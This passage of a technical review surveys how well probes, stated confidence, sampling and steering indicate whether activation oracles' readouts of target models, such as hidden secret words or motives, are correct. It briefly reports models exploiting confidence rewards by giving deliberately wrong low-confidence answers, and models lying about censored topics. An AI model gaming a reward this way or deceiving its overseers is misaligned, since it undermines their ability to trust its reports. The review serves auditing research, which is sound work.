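In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report that a probe detected a model's errors far better than the model's stated confidence did. They trained the probe on the model's activations at the end of its solutions to 100 math problems and tested it on 200 others. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe predicted which solutions were wrong with an AUROC of 0.953. The model's stated confidence, on a scale up to 5, averaged 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.674. This AUROC is weak, but better than that of the written confidence of any of the four oracles. P(True), a method close to label scoring that uses the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, reached only 0.721, which closed little of the gap with the probe.

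The score of 0.953 came from the best of five models tested on new problems, and the other four scored between 0.72 and 0.85. The probe may have learned to recognize hard problems more than wrong solutions. When Yuan and colleagues generated twelve solutions per problem and kept the one the probe rated best, 62% of the chosen solutions were correct, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the twelve was correct on 88% of the problems, so a probe that could reliably tell right from wrong solutions to the same problem would have done much better. A probe like this on an oracle could help an auditor decide which questions' answers to distrust, but not which of two readouts to believe when both answer the same question.

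Stated confidence does much better in a model trained for forecasting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events, which gives a probability with each forecast. On 3,020 forecasts, the stated probability had an AUROC of 0.758, almost the same as the 0.756 of a probe on the model's activations. The stated probability was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.093 compared with 0.044 for the probe. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time.

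Sarfati and colleagues repeated the test on two general models without changing their weights, and the probe did better on both measures. The ECE was 0.054 for the probe and 0.287 for the stated probability on GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.102 and 0.255 on GLM-4.5-Air. The probe's lead in AUROC was 0.099 on GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.092 on GLM-4.5-Air. In some cases the model had already written its answer or a probability in its reasoning, which might have helped the probe. Without those cases, the lead rose slightly to 0.110 on GLM-4.5-Air but shrank to 0.055 on GLM-4.7-Flash, where the confidence interval included zero.

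Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found another large gap in Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model that reported close to the maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions. The AUROCs from these studies vary widely:

| Model and task | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, math | 0.953 | 0.674 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 0.805 | 0.554 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.768 | 0.669 |
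| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.756 | 0.758 |

A preregistered test in *Not One Belief* (2026) also found no clear gap between a correctness probe and stated confidence after a user had argued for a wrong answer. The probe was trained and fixed in advance, and its advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. *Not One Belief* had also predicted that stated confidence would rise under this pressure, but it fell by 0.17.

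### Uncertainty and error as separate features

The phrase "internal signal" can refer to a model's uncertainty or to something that tracks its errors. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used sparse autoencoders to separate the two in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model about 7,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities over the four options, which is a likelihood measure rather than a written confidence. They called the lowest-entropy quarter of answers confident and the highest-entropy quarter uncertain.

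A feature met the uncertainty test if, among correct answers, it was more active when the model was uncertain. It met the error test if, among confident answers, it was more active when the model was wrong. In Llama, 700 features met only the uncertainty test, 255 only the error test, and 102 both.

Patel and colleagues then switched off individual features. Removing one uncertainty feature could lower Llama's accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points, while removing one error feature changed it by 0.03 points on average. A feature can apparently track errors without affecting the answer, which would help explain why a probe can find a signal that never appears in the text.

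The categories are fragile. When the researchers split the answers at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's error features stayed in their category. They also didn't correct for testing so many features, so some of the 255 probably passed by chance.

Three of the features that met both tests were enough to predict whether Llama was right with an AUROC of 0.787. However, the entropy of the answer probabilities reached 0.805, so in this case an auditor would learn nothing from the features beyond what likelihood already provides. A few features may miss much of the signal, though. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, a much older model, no single feature explained as much as 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes on the whole activation explained more than 35%.

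Patel and colleagues also tested self-report by adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. Llama chose it on 9% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 61.9% to only 63.7%. A classifier trained on the three features did slightly better, raising accuracy to 66.0% by skipping about 10% of questions. The classifier's main advantage is its adjustable threshold, which allowed it to reach 81% accuracy by skipping 47% of questions.

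The corresponding experiment for an activation oracle would train a probe on the oracle's activations at the end of its first reply, using ten of the secret words, and test it on the other ten. If the probe ranked answers much better than label scoring does, the oracle would have a signal that neither form of self-report brings out. If it did no better, the problem would be that the oracle lacks the information, not that it expresses it badly.

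### Is any of this introspection?

A self-report is introspective if it depends on the model's internal state, and not only on what any reader could infer from the question and the answer. Cacioli describes some of the best evidence that models can report confidence introspectively, from experiments by Kumaran and colleagues (2026). They found that a language model computes a confidence while generating its answer, stores it in the activations near the answer, and retrieves it when asked. The stored values explained differences in stated confidence that the token probabilities did not. On this evidence, the stated confidence is more than a guess the model makes by rereading its answer.

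Other results suggest that stated confidence depends more on the question than on the answer. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of their forecaster answer without reasoning first, its stated confidence barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that replies with the same answer can have different stated confidences.

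Judging confidence mostly from the question could be a particular handicap for oracles. An ordinary model can often tell an easy math problem from a hard one by reading it. In the benchmark, the oracle gets one of only three questions, all asking for a secret word, so the wording gives almost no information about how hard a sample is. Any useful difference in confidence has to come from the injected activations or the oracle's own first reply. The oracles write nearly the same number every time, as a model that mostly judges the question would.

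The signal in label scoring may not be introspective either. Almost every incorrect free-text answer is empty or something like "secret" or "yes". Anyone could guess that "secret" is a poor answer to "What is the secret word?" without seeing the activations, and the oracle may rate it lower for the same reason. To test this, researchers could give the original chat model the question and the oracle's answer, with no activations injected, and score the same five labels. If the AUROC stayed near 0.8, label scoring would be measuring how plausible the answer looks. That works on this benchmark, but it would fail on a wrong readout that sounds reasonable, such as a false but specific motive.

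Some language models are better at self-report than these oracles. In tests by Del and colleagues, models that reasoned at length before answering gave confidence estimates that did better than sampling agreement. It is an open question whether training can bring an oracle to that level.

### Training a model to state its confidence

The most direct approach is to show a model examples of good confidence statements. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered experiment. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct replies set the confidence it should state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Computing this number requires the correct answer to each question, although the paper calls the method self-consistency.

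When the model was trained only on questions where its most common answer was right, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, which triggered the preregistered stopping rule. The filter had left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a confidence target of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from.

Cacioli then removed the filter, an unplanned change. On new trivia questions, AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidences stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets, not from practice with the format. But the model now wrote only 5% or 95%, about equally often. It was right on 22% of the answers at 5% and 77% of those at 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy still fell to 50%, and on a different test, MMLU, the AUROC was only 0.616.

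Reinforcement learning can reward a model for both correct answers and honest confidence. A common reward for an answer with stated confidence c is

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. For an answer that has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gains by stating its true confidence and by being right more often.

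*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the balance between the two terms matters. Without the first z, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p). An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right then earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Doubling the squared term causes a similar problem, because an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12 at best. In the paper's experiments, models exploited such rewards on some questions. An oracle trained this way might learn to give useless answers with low confidence whenever a secret is hard to find.

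A good reward may still fail if the model never writes low numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested three models that stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using only the replies it generates. The researchers prove that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to the probability that the model writes it, so the probability of a rare value hardly changes even when that value is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle, which writes "100" almost every time, would be an extreme case.

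Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidences before reinforcement learning starts. The target confidence for each reply is halfway between the model's success rate on the question over 50 attempts and the correctness of that reply (1 or 0). On a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, a correct reply gets a target of 0.7 and an incorrect one gets 0.2. The targets for that question still average 0.4, but the model also learns to distinguish between its answers to the same question. The fine-tuning examples are then chosen so that each target appears equally often.

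The results for Qwen3-8B, as ECE and then AUROC, are averages over eight math tests, similar to the training data, and eight tests of other kinds:

| Training | Math | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344, 0.719 | 0.469, 0.657 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.142, 0.799 | 0.255, 0.612 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.145, 0.824 | 0.312, 0.694 |
| Both | 0.086, 0.863 | 0.182, 0.713 |

Training can repair self-report on questions like those in the training data, but the improvement carries over only partly to other questions, where the ECE after both stages is about twice as high. Wang and colleagues also trained versions that stated "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a number. After both stages, these reached an AUROC of 0.796 on math, compared with 0.863 for the versions that stated numbers. So a number can carry more information than a few labels once a model has learned to use the scale.

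Even a model trained for calibration may leave information in its activations unused. Sarfati and colleagues applied a related training method to Qwen3-8B and tested it on competition math problems. A probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.929, against 0.865 for the next-best signal, the probability of its response tokens. However, stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe after recalibration (0.125 against 0.143).

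*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* proposes training the spread of a model's answers, rather than a stated confidence number, so that semantic entropy better predicts whether an answer is correct. For oracles, this would improve a signal that already works, but it requires several replies per question.

Labels for training an oracle are easy to get. The training data of Karvonen and colleagues include about 400,000 questions about activations with known answers, so a reward could compare the oracle's stated confidence with its correctness on each one. Getting this training to transfer is harder, because most of those are yes-or-no questions about something like the sentiment of a review, which is very different from a hidden motive. Stated confidence can become less informative even when the task stays the same. The AUROC of the forecaster studied by Sarfati and colleagues fell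 from 0.758 to 0.587 on questions from a different news source.

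## Steering: whether the answer survives a change in the intervention

Stated confidence fails on current oracles because they write nearly the same number every time. With steering, the auditor instead changes the oracle's internal state slightly and checks whether the answer changes. If an unsure oracle is easier to push to a different answer, stability could serve as a confidence score.

### Are unsure models easier to push?

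The idea comes from Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* They studied Llama-3.2 3B Instruct on four multiple-choice questions, chosen because the model's most common answer came up only four to six times in ten attempts.

The method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) measures uncertainty partway through a solution. At each token, it substitutes likely alternatives, generates many continuations from each, and weights the final answers by how probable the alternatives were. This gives the probability of each final answer at that point in the text. Analyzing a single solution takes millions of tokens.

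The team then tried to steer the model toward a chosen answer. They averaged the activations from 500 solutions that ended with that answer and subtracted the average from 500 that ended with another. They added the resulting vector at one token and at every token generated afterwards, sampled ten continuations, and measured how much more often the chosen answer appeared than without steering.

In one question, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit and later for 25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit. At the 114th token the model wrote "loss", and the model's probability moved from "3% profit" to "3% loss". Steering toward "3% profit" worked fairly often before that token and almost never after it. Across all tokens, steering success correlated with the unsteered probability of "3% profit" at 0.57 on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over the four questions was 0.64.

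This is weaker support for a confidence score than it first appears. The correlation shows that steering toward an answer works better when the model might have given that answer anyway, which is narrower than a general link with uncertainty. It also compares tokens within one solution rather than different questions. In the book example, the model became hard to steer when it committed to the wrong answer. Resistance to steering reflects commitment, which is useful to an auditor only if the model mostly commits to correct answers.

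*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. It treats the context and the steering vector as two influences on the same belief, which together determine when the model's behavior switches. For example, suppose steering adds 1 to the logit of "ship". The answer changes if "blue" was ahead by 0.5, but not if it was ahead by 3.

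*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) measures that margin more directly in ordinary language models. Its method, CCPS, finds how much an activation must change to flip the predicted token. The required change tends to be larger when the answer is correct. CCPS trains a classifier on this and other features, so it needs labeled answers.

The relation CCPS learns may not carry over to new questions. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) compared CCPS with its own method. On Mistral-7B, CCPS lowered the ECE from 0.18 to 0.08 on MMLU. On ARC-Challenge, a science test not in CCPS's training data, it raised the ECE from 0.09 to 0.25.

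### Injection sensitivity

Torrielli and colleagues adapted the idea to activation oracles by varying the injection strength s. The oracle answers the same question without randomness at s = 0.5, 0.75, 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5. As in sampling agreement, the confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one. An oracle that answers "secret" at s = 0.5 and "blue" at the other four strengths has a confidence of 0.8 in "blue".

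These changes alter the oracle's state substantially. If the target's activation is perpendicular to the oracle's own, the cosine similarity between the combined vector and the target's activation is s / √(1 + s²). It rises from 0.45 at s = 0.5 to 0.71 at the default s = 1 and 0.83 at s = 1.5.

But Zur and colleagues used a vector that pointed toward a particular rival answer, whereas changing s only makes the target's activation stronger or weaker. An oracle that ignored the activation would give the same answer at every strength and get a confidence of 1. This is a realistic concern because many of the oracles' wrong answers, such as "secret", could come from the question alone.

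The results are poor:

| Oracle | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 0.404 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.501 | 0.725 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21% | 0.649 | 0.495 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 0.469 | 0.682 |

Injection sensitivity separates right answers from wrong ones moderately well on three oracles and not at all on Gemma-2-9B. On every oracle, its AUROC is lower than that of the answer probability, which takes one generation instead of five.

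### Why the confidence is too high

Torrielli and colleagues blame the poor calibration on how few values the confidence can take. With five strengths, it can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, and they consider five values too few to express a probability.

Having only five possible values can't be the main reason for the high ECE. Rounding a perfectly calibrated confidence to the nearest of these values would change it by at most 0.2, so the ECE could not exceed 0.2. The measured errors are two to three times that limit. Sampling agreement with five replies has the same five possible values, and its ECE is between 0.11 and 0.20 at temperatures tuned for each oracle.

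The benchmark's recalibration results point the same way. Torrielli and colleagues used a random half of the samples to learn what each confidence value should be, and tested the corrected values on the other half. With three of their four recalibration methods, the ECE of injection sensitivity fell below 0.02 on all four oracles. The corrected score still has at most five values. (As with the written confidence, a low ECE after recalibration doesn't make the score informative.)

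The larger problem is that the answers rarely change when the steering strength does. If the confidence is too high in every bin, its average equals the accuracy plus the ECE, which gives 0.82 on Qwen3-8B, 0.73 on Qwen3.6-27B, 0.86 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.90 on Gemma-3-27B. So about four of the five steering strengths give the same answer on average, although most of the answers are wrong.

The number of wrong answers that never change can be estimated from the NLL. Such an answer has confidence 1 and adds about 23 to the sum, judging by the NLL of the written confidence on Gemma-2-9B. An answer at any of the other four confidence values adds at most 1.6. Injection sensitivity has an NLL of 10.9 on Gemma-2-9B, so 43% to 47% of all samples must be wrong answers that stayed the same at every strength. Since only 21% of the answers are correct, at least two thirds of the answers that never changed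 must be wrong.

Torrielli and colleagues still consider the method useful as a yes-or-no check of stability. But by the same calculation, at most 76% of the answers that never changed are correct on Qwen3-8B, 66% on Qwen3.6-27B and 62% on Gemma-3-27B. A stable answer from these oracles is therefore not enough to act on, though an unstable one may be a reason for doubt.

Two changes might improve the method. Adding a run at s = 0, with no injection, would identify answers that the oracle gives regardless of the activations. Recording the answer's probability at each strength would also show changes in probability that don't alter the written answer, such as a fall from 0.9 to 0.4 that still leaves "blue" as the most likely answer.

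### Power sampling

The benchmark groups two other readouts with injection sensitivity because they were also designed with the steered oracle in mind. Both use power sampling, which Karan and Du introduced in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) to improve a language model's reasoning without more training. Power sampling raises the probability p(x) that the model assigns to each complete text x to a power α above 1, then rescales the results to sum to one, which favors texts that were already probable.

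This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose an oracle replies "blue" and stops with probability 0.4, or starts with "The" with probability 0.6 and continues in one of ten equally likely ways. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "The" rises to 0.69. With α = 2, "blue" gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and each of the ten longer replies gets 0.06² = 0.0036, so after normalizing, the probability of "blue" rises to 0.82.

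Rescaling exactly would require the probability of every possible text. Samplers avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only compares two texts at a time. In the version that *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) describes, each step has three parts:

1. Pick a random position in the current text x.
2. Keep everything before that position and generate a new ending, which gives a candidate text y.
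3. Replace x with y with the probability below. Otherwise keep x.

min(1, [p(y)^α · q(x)] / [p(x)^α · q(y)])

Here q is the probability of generating each ending in the second part. Dividing by q corrects for endings that come up often only because they are easy to generate. After enough steps, the chain visits each text with a frequency close to its probability under the power distribution.

Torrielli and colleagues build a reply in four blocks of five tokens, with five steps per block, and generate new endings at a temperature of 1/α. They try α = 2, 4 and 8.

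### Why the acceptance rate says little

The first power-sampling readout is the share of the 20 steps in which the chain accepts the new ending. A low acceptance rate was meant to reveal an oracle that moves between several answers, but the AUROC is only 0.49 to 0.60 across the oracles and settings, and the ECE is 0.52 to 0.77.

The formula explains much of this. When the ending is a single token, generating it at a temperature of 1/α already gives the power distribution, so q(y) is proportional to p(y)^α. The terms in the ratio then cancel, and the chain accepts every proposal. So an oracle split evenly between "blue" and "ship" would have the same acceptance rate as one that was certain. For longer endings, the ratio depends on how concentrated the next-token probabilities are along each text. In the example above, the chain would accept every move from a longer reply to "blue" and one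 in ten moves the other way, whichever reply was right.

Torrielli and colleagues give a different explanation, that the oracle puts almost all its probability on one answer, so the chain has little to reject. This can't fully explain the high acceptance rate, because the chains accept nearly everything even when they end on different answers. On Qwen3.6-27B with α = 2, the average acceptance rate is about 96%, but across ten separate chains, the most common answer made up at most 62% of the results on average.

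Choosing positions differently may raise acceptance further. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the standard sampler picks positions uniformly, so many of its steps fall where the model has almost no alternative.

### Agreement between chains

The second power-sampling readout runs ten chains with different random seeds and uses the share that end on the most common answer. It works much better than the acceptance rate. The table compares it at α = 2, its best setting, with ordinary sampling agreement over twenty replies. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC:

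| Oracle | Chains, α = 2 | Sampling, T = 0.5 | Sampling, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.263, 0.803 | 0.193, 0.810 | 0.057, 0.829 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.390, 0.858 | 0.327, 0.864 | 0.147, 0.851 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.504, 0.652 | 0.480, 0.674 | 0.177, 0.724 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.374, 0.808 | 0.362, 0.840 | 0.134, 0.887 |

On the two Qwen oracles, the chains discriminate about as well as ordinary sampling at T = 1.0 but take about five times as long. They discriminate clearly worse on the two Gemma oracles, and their calibration is worse everywhere.

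The chains' results are closest to ordinary sampling at T = 0.5. That makes sense for such short answers, since the two methods give identical distributions when the reply is a single token. An auditor could get nearly the same signal by lowering the temperature. Raising α weakens the signal, because nearly all the chains then end on the answer the oracle would give without randomness. At α = 8 the AUROC is between 0.55 and 0.67.

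Power sampling might help more with long answers, where many different texts are possible, but the evidence is mixed. Karan and Du reported that it did better than reinforcement learning on a set of math problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a smaller base model solved 10% of 90 harder competition problems whether it used power sampling or ordinary sampling. Over the full set of 120 competition problems, power sampling raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%.

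Of the three readouts, only injection sensitivity varies the intervention. The other two keep s at 1 and vary only how the oracle generates its text, so they belong with sampling agreement and don't test whether an answer stays the same when the steering changes.

### A stronger injection to improve the oracle

Researchers also adjust the injection strength to improve answers rather than to measure confidence. Bauer and colleagues doubled it as the last of several changes to their training recipe. The overall gain was small, but their hallucination score (higher is better) rose from 79% to 85%. They suggest that a stronger injection helps the oracle give the activations enough weight, because language models tend to spread their attention fairly evenly over tokens and a single token seldom determines a whole answer.

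The benchmark measures injection sensitivity at five strengths centered on 1, the value its oracles were trained with. For an oracle trained at 2, all five would be weaker than the strength used in training, and an answer might change only because the injection was too weak.

### Steering a model to correct its confidence

CORAL (Miao, Cho and Ungar) uses a probe on a model's activations to correct the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. For each option, the probe uses that option's activations to predict the gap between the ideal probability (1 if the option is correct, 0 if not) and the probability the model gave it. The code shifts these predictions so that they sum to zero, adds them to the model's probabilities, replaces negative results with zero, and rescales.

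Suppose a model assigns three options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Adding corrections of −0.20, +0.25 and −0.05 gives 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15, so the second option becomes the answer. The formula changes the output probabilities, not the activations, although Miao and colleagues call this steering.

CORAL raised accuracy by 10% and lowered the ECE by 50% on average across three models with about 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 61% to 64% and its ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.03. On RACE, a reading test, its accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but its ECE, already low at 0.03, barely changed. Average gains were similar on four tests that were not in the training data.

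A forced-choice question to an oracle has the same form as a multiple-choice question, so CORAL could in principle correct it. But each CORAL probe needed at least 8,400 labeled training questions, and twenty secret words offer much less variety.

In their work on stated confidence, Miao and Ungar asked a model the same questions under eleven prompts that called for different levels of confidence, then built steering vectors from the differences in its activations. Adding the vectors at every token of the answer gave the most stable results. This method is meant to change the confidence a model states, whereas injection sensitivity is meant to infer confidence from how the model reacts.

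### Steering the target to test a claim

An auditor can also check a readout by steering the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a rhyming couplet. The first line ends with "grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was planning the rhyme.

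To test this, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The NLA's reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into two activations. They subtracted the original's activation from the edited one's, scaled the difference to a chosen fraction of the length of the target's activation at the line break, and added it to that activation.

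When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some endings were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem with an edit that did not name the desired output. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector.

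In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the edited state affects the model's choice but question whether it is a belief about rewards. A representation of the task instructions, or a tendency toward a certain output, could respond to steering in the same way. They still regard intervention as a better test than reconstruction, which only checks whether a description identifies the right activation. A false description could pass that check if its wording led the reconstructor to nearly the same vector.

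The success rate of about one half doesn't translate into 50% confidence in the readout. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that steering could fail even if the model was planning to write "rabbit", because the plan might be spread over several tokens, matter more at another layer, or be lost in an imperfect reconstruction. Steering can also succeed when parts of the explanation are wrong. The explanation they edited quoted lines that were not in the prompt, such as a request to fix a poem, and steering still worked. The experiment supports the claim that the model was planning a rhyme with "rabbit", but it doesn't produce a score that an auditor could use to rank that readout against others.

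## When a confident answer says little about the target model

Steering the target tests a readout against the target's own behavior. The four confidence signals never do this. They examine only the oracle, so they can be high even if the target's activations had no effect on the answer. The argument has four steps:

1. Every signal measures how the oracle distributes its probability over possible answers.
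2. That distribution depends on the injected activations, the question, and what the oracle learned in training.
3. The question and the training can make one answer probable and stable on their own.
4. So a confident answer need not contain any information about the target.

Step 1 is true by construction, since every signal comes from the oracle's own probabilities or replies. Steps 2 and 3 need evidence.

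### Same activations, different oracle, different answer

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained several oracles for Qwen3-8B on the same questions and answers, varying only which model supplied the activations during training. They then tested the oracles on targets that hid one of five words.

An oracle trained on the original chat model's activations named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a target with a different secret managed 71%, and oracles trained on a target with the same secret only 35%. (These figures are for the targets that gave hints freely and had no unrelated chat in their training data. The activations came from the targets' responses, so the 94% isn't comparable with the benchmark's 41%.)

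The clearest case is a target that hid both "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on a "leaf" target gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on a "moon" target did the reverse. A linear probe on the failing oracles' own activations still identified the hidden word far more often than chance, so the information had reached the oracles even though their answers did not reflect it. These oracles were also often confident in a wrong word, so an auditor could not have relied on their confidence to catch the error.

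The form of the question also affects the answer, since Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to yes/no questions and models can favor an option because of its position.

### Answers that don't need the activations

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tests the released Qwen3 oracles on questions closer to a real audit. In one test, the target model had to solve an arithmetic problem without writing any reasoning. The researchers recorded its activations before it answered and asked the oracle about the number the target would give.

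The right answers in the four published examples range from −8369 to 2408. The oracle gave 10 all four times when asked whether the model was about to produce a number. When asked what the model was planning to answer, it gave 12 for two problems and 123456789 for a third. It gave the same numbers even for 1 + 1.

An oracle that gives the same answer to every problem would probably also give it in most of twenty random replies and at most injection strengths. This is an inference, since Jakkli and colleagues computed no confidence scores. They also note that the correct number may have ranked high among the oracle's less likely answers, which they did not check.

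A different problem appears when the oracle has learned the same facts as the target. Qwen3 models have learned about several topics that are censored in China but often lie about them or refuse to discuss them. The researchers asked the oracle whether the target was hiding information about three such topics. They also asked it without injecting any activations, and put the same questions to an ordinary copy of Qwen that saw the conversation as text. The table shows how often each one detected the censorship:

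| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Nine results per column are too few to show that removing the activations helps, but the oracle clearly didn't need them. It is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, and the fine-tuning seems to have weakened the censorship, so it could answer from its own knowledge.

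This kind of error is harder to catch than the repeated 10 because the answer is true of the target. A calibration study would count it as correct, so high confidence in it would look justified. The confidence would become misleading only when the auditor examined the kind of target audits are meant for, one that differs from the oracle in what it has learned or in its goals.

### Text inversion

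In the censorship test, the activations were unnecessary. With text inversion, they affect the answer, but only by revealing nearby text that the auditor could have read directly. Oracles are probably good at recovering this text because Karvonen and colleagues trained them mostly to predict the tokens around an activation.

To test for it, Jakkli and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed the target's situation. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and one that lacked a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. From the target's solutions they took 54 neutral passages, such as "That means we only need to", that fit either version. They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information:

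| Problem | Text at the recorded tokens | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Target's own solution | 59% |
| Incomplete | Target's own solution | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the solution to the complete problem | 57% |

When the tokens were identical, the oracle gave the same classification for the complete and incomplete problems in 53 of 54 cases. According to the detailed results, it never correctly named the missing fact, though the post's summary counts one success. Without the text that the target writes when it is confused, the rate dropped from 78%, even though the fact was still missing. This suggests that the oracle had been responding to that text.

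If the 54 passages were independent, 53 matches would be compatible with the answers truly differing up to about 10% of the time. The passages come from only 25 pairs, so the uncertainty is larger. It is also unclear whether the activations at such neutral tokens represent the missing fact. A probe trained to tell the two situations apart would help answer this. The oracle's probabilities may also have changed without changing its written classification.

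Another test concerned backtracking, when a model stops and reconsiders its reasoning. The researchers took 15 cases, edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, and kept the recorded tokens the same. The oracle's answer followed the change in eight cases, but each time it only repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. In one of them, the target was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit made it check the last digit instead of using an algebraic identity. The oracle mentioned the last digit, but the words "units digit" came right before the recorded tokens. In the other seven, the oracle either didn't update its answer or got the new reason wrong.

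Oracles can, however, pick up something in the activations that isn't yet visible in the text. When the researchers steered a target very slightly toward talking like a pirate, the oracle mentioned the sea and adventure, while a language model that read the target's text did not detect the change. On a multiple-choice test about backtracking, the oracle scored 66% and a model that saw only the recorded tokens scored 47%, but the test had 15 questions, so the difference is three answers.

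The oracle's best AUROC for detecting sycophancy was 0.60, on ten sycophantic responses and ten others. A probe reached 0.77, but it was scored on its own training data. One of the original oracles did much better on a similar task in later tests by Bauer and colleagues, so the low score may partly reflect the design of the first test. Jakkli and colleagues say they may have evaluated the oracles wrongly or used them for the wrong things.

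### Earlier tools had the same problem

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether readouts reveal anything that isn't available from the target model's input. It studies Patchscopes and the trained decoder from *LatentQA*, two predecessors of activation oracles.

Both tools had done well on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder averaged 64% accuracy across six kinds of fact, but so did the same Llama model when given only the input text and the question. Patchscopes reached 38%, even though the scoring gave it one attempt per layer. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model scored 68% and the decoder 61%.

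Li and colleagues then trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from activations. An ordinary Llama model that answered from the reconstructed text again averaged 64%. Text inversion would therefore be enough to explain the decoder's whole score, though this doesn't prove that the decoder works that way.

To separate the target's knowledge from the decoder's, researchers trained targets on biographies of invented people. When the names fit the biographies, so that a person's name suggested a nationality, the decoder gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the names before training the target, accuracy fell to 3%. With made-up names and made-up attributes, accuracy was 0%, although the target had learned the facts. For the target trained on shuffled attributes, the decoder's answers matched the original stereotypes better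 than they matched what the target had learned.

In the reverse experiment, the decoder was trained on made-up facts that the target had never seen. It then gave these facts as readouts of the target in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had only about ten possible answers, but the made-up answers could only have come from the decoder's own training.

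The experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters, and neither tool was trained as broadly as an activation oracle. Li and colleagues also didn't measure confidence. Their results support step 3 for this family of tools but can't show how often current oracles answer this way.

### Why the secret-word task is harder to fool

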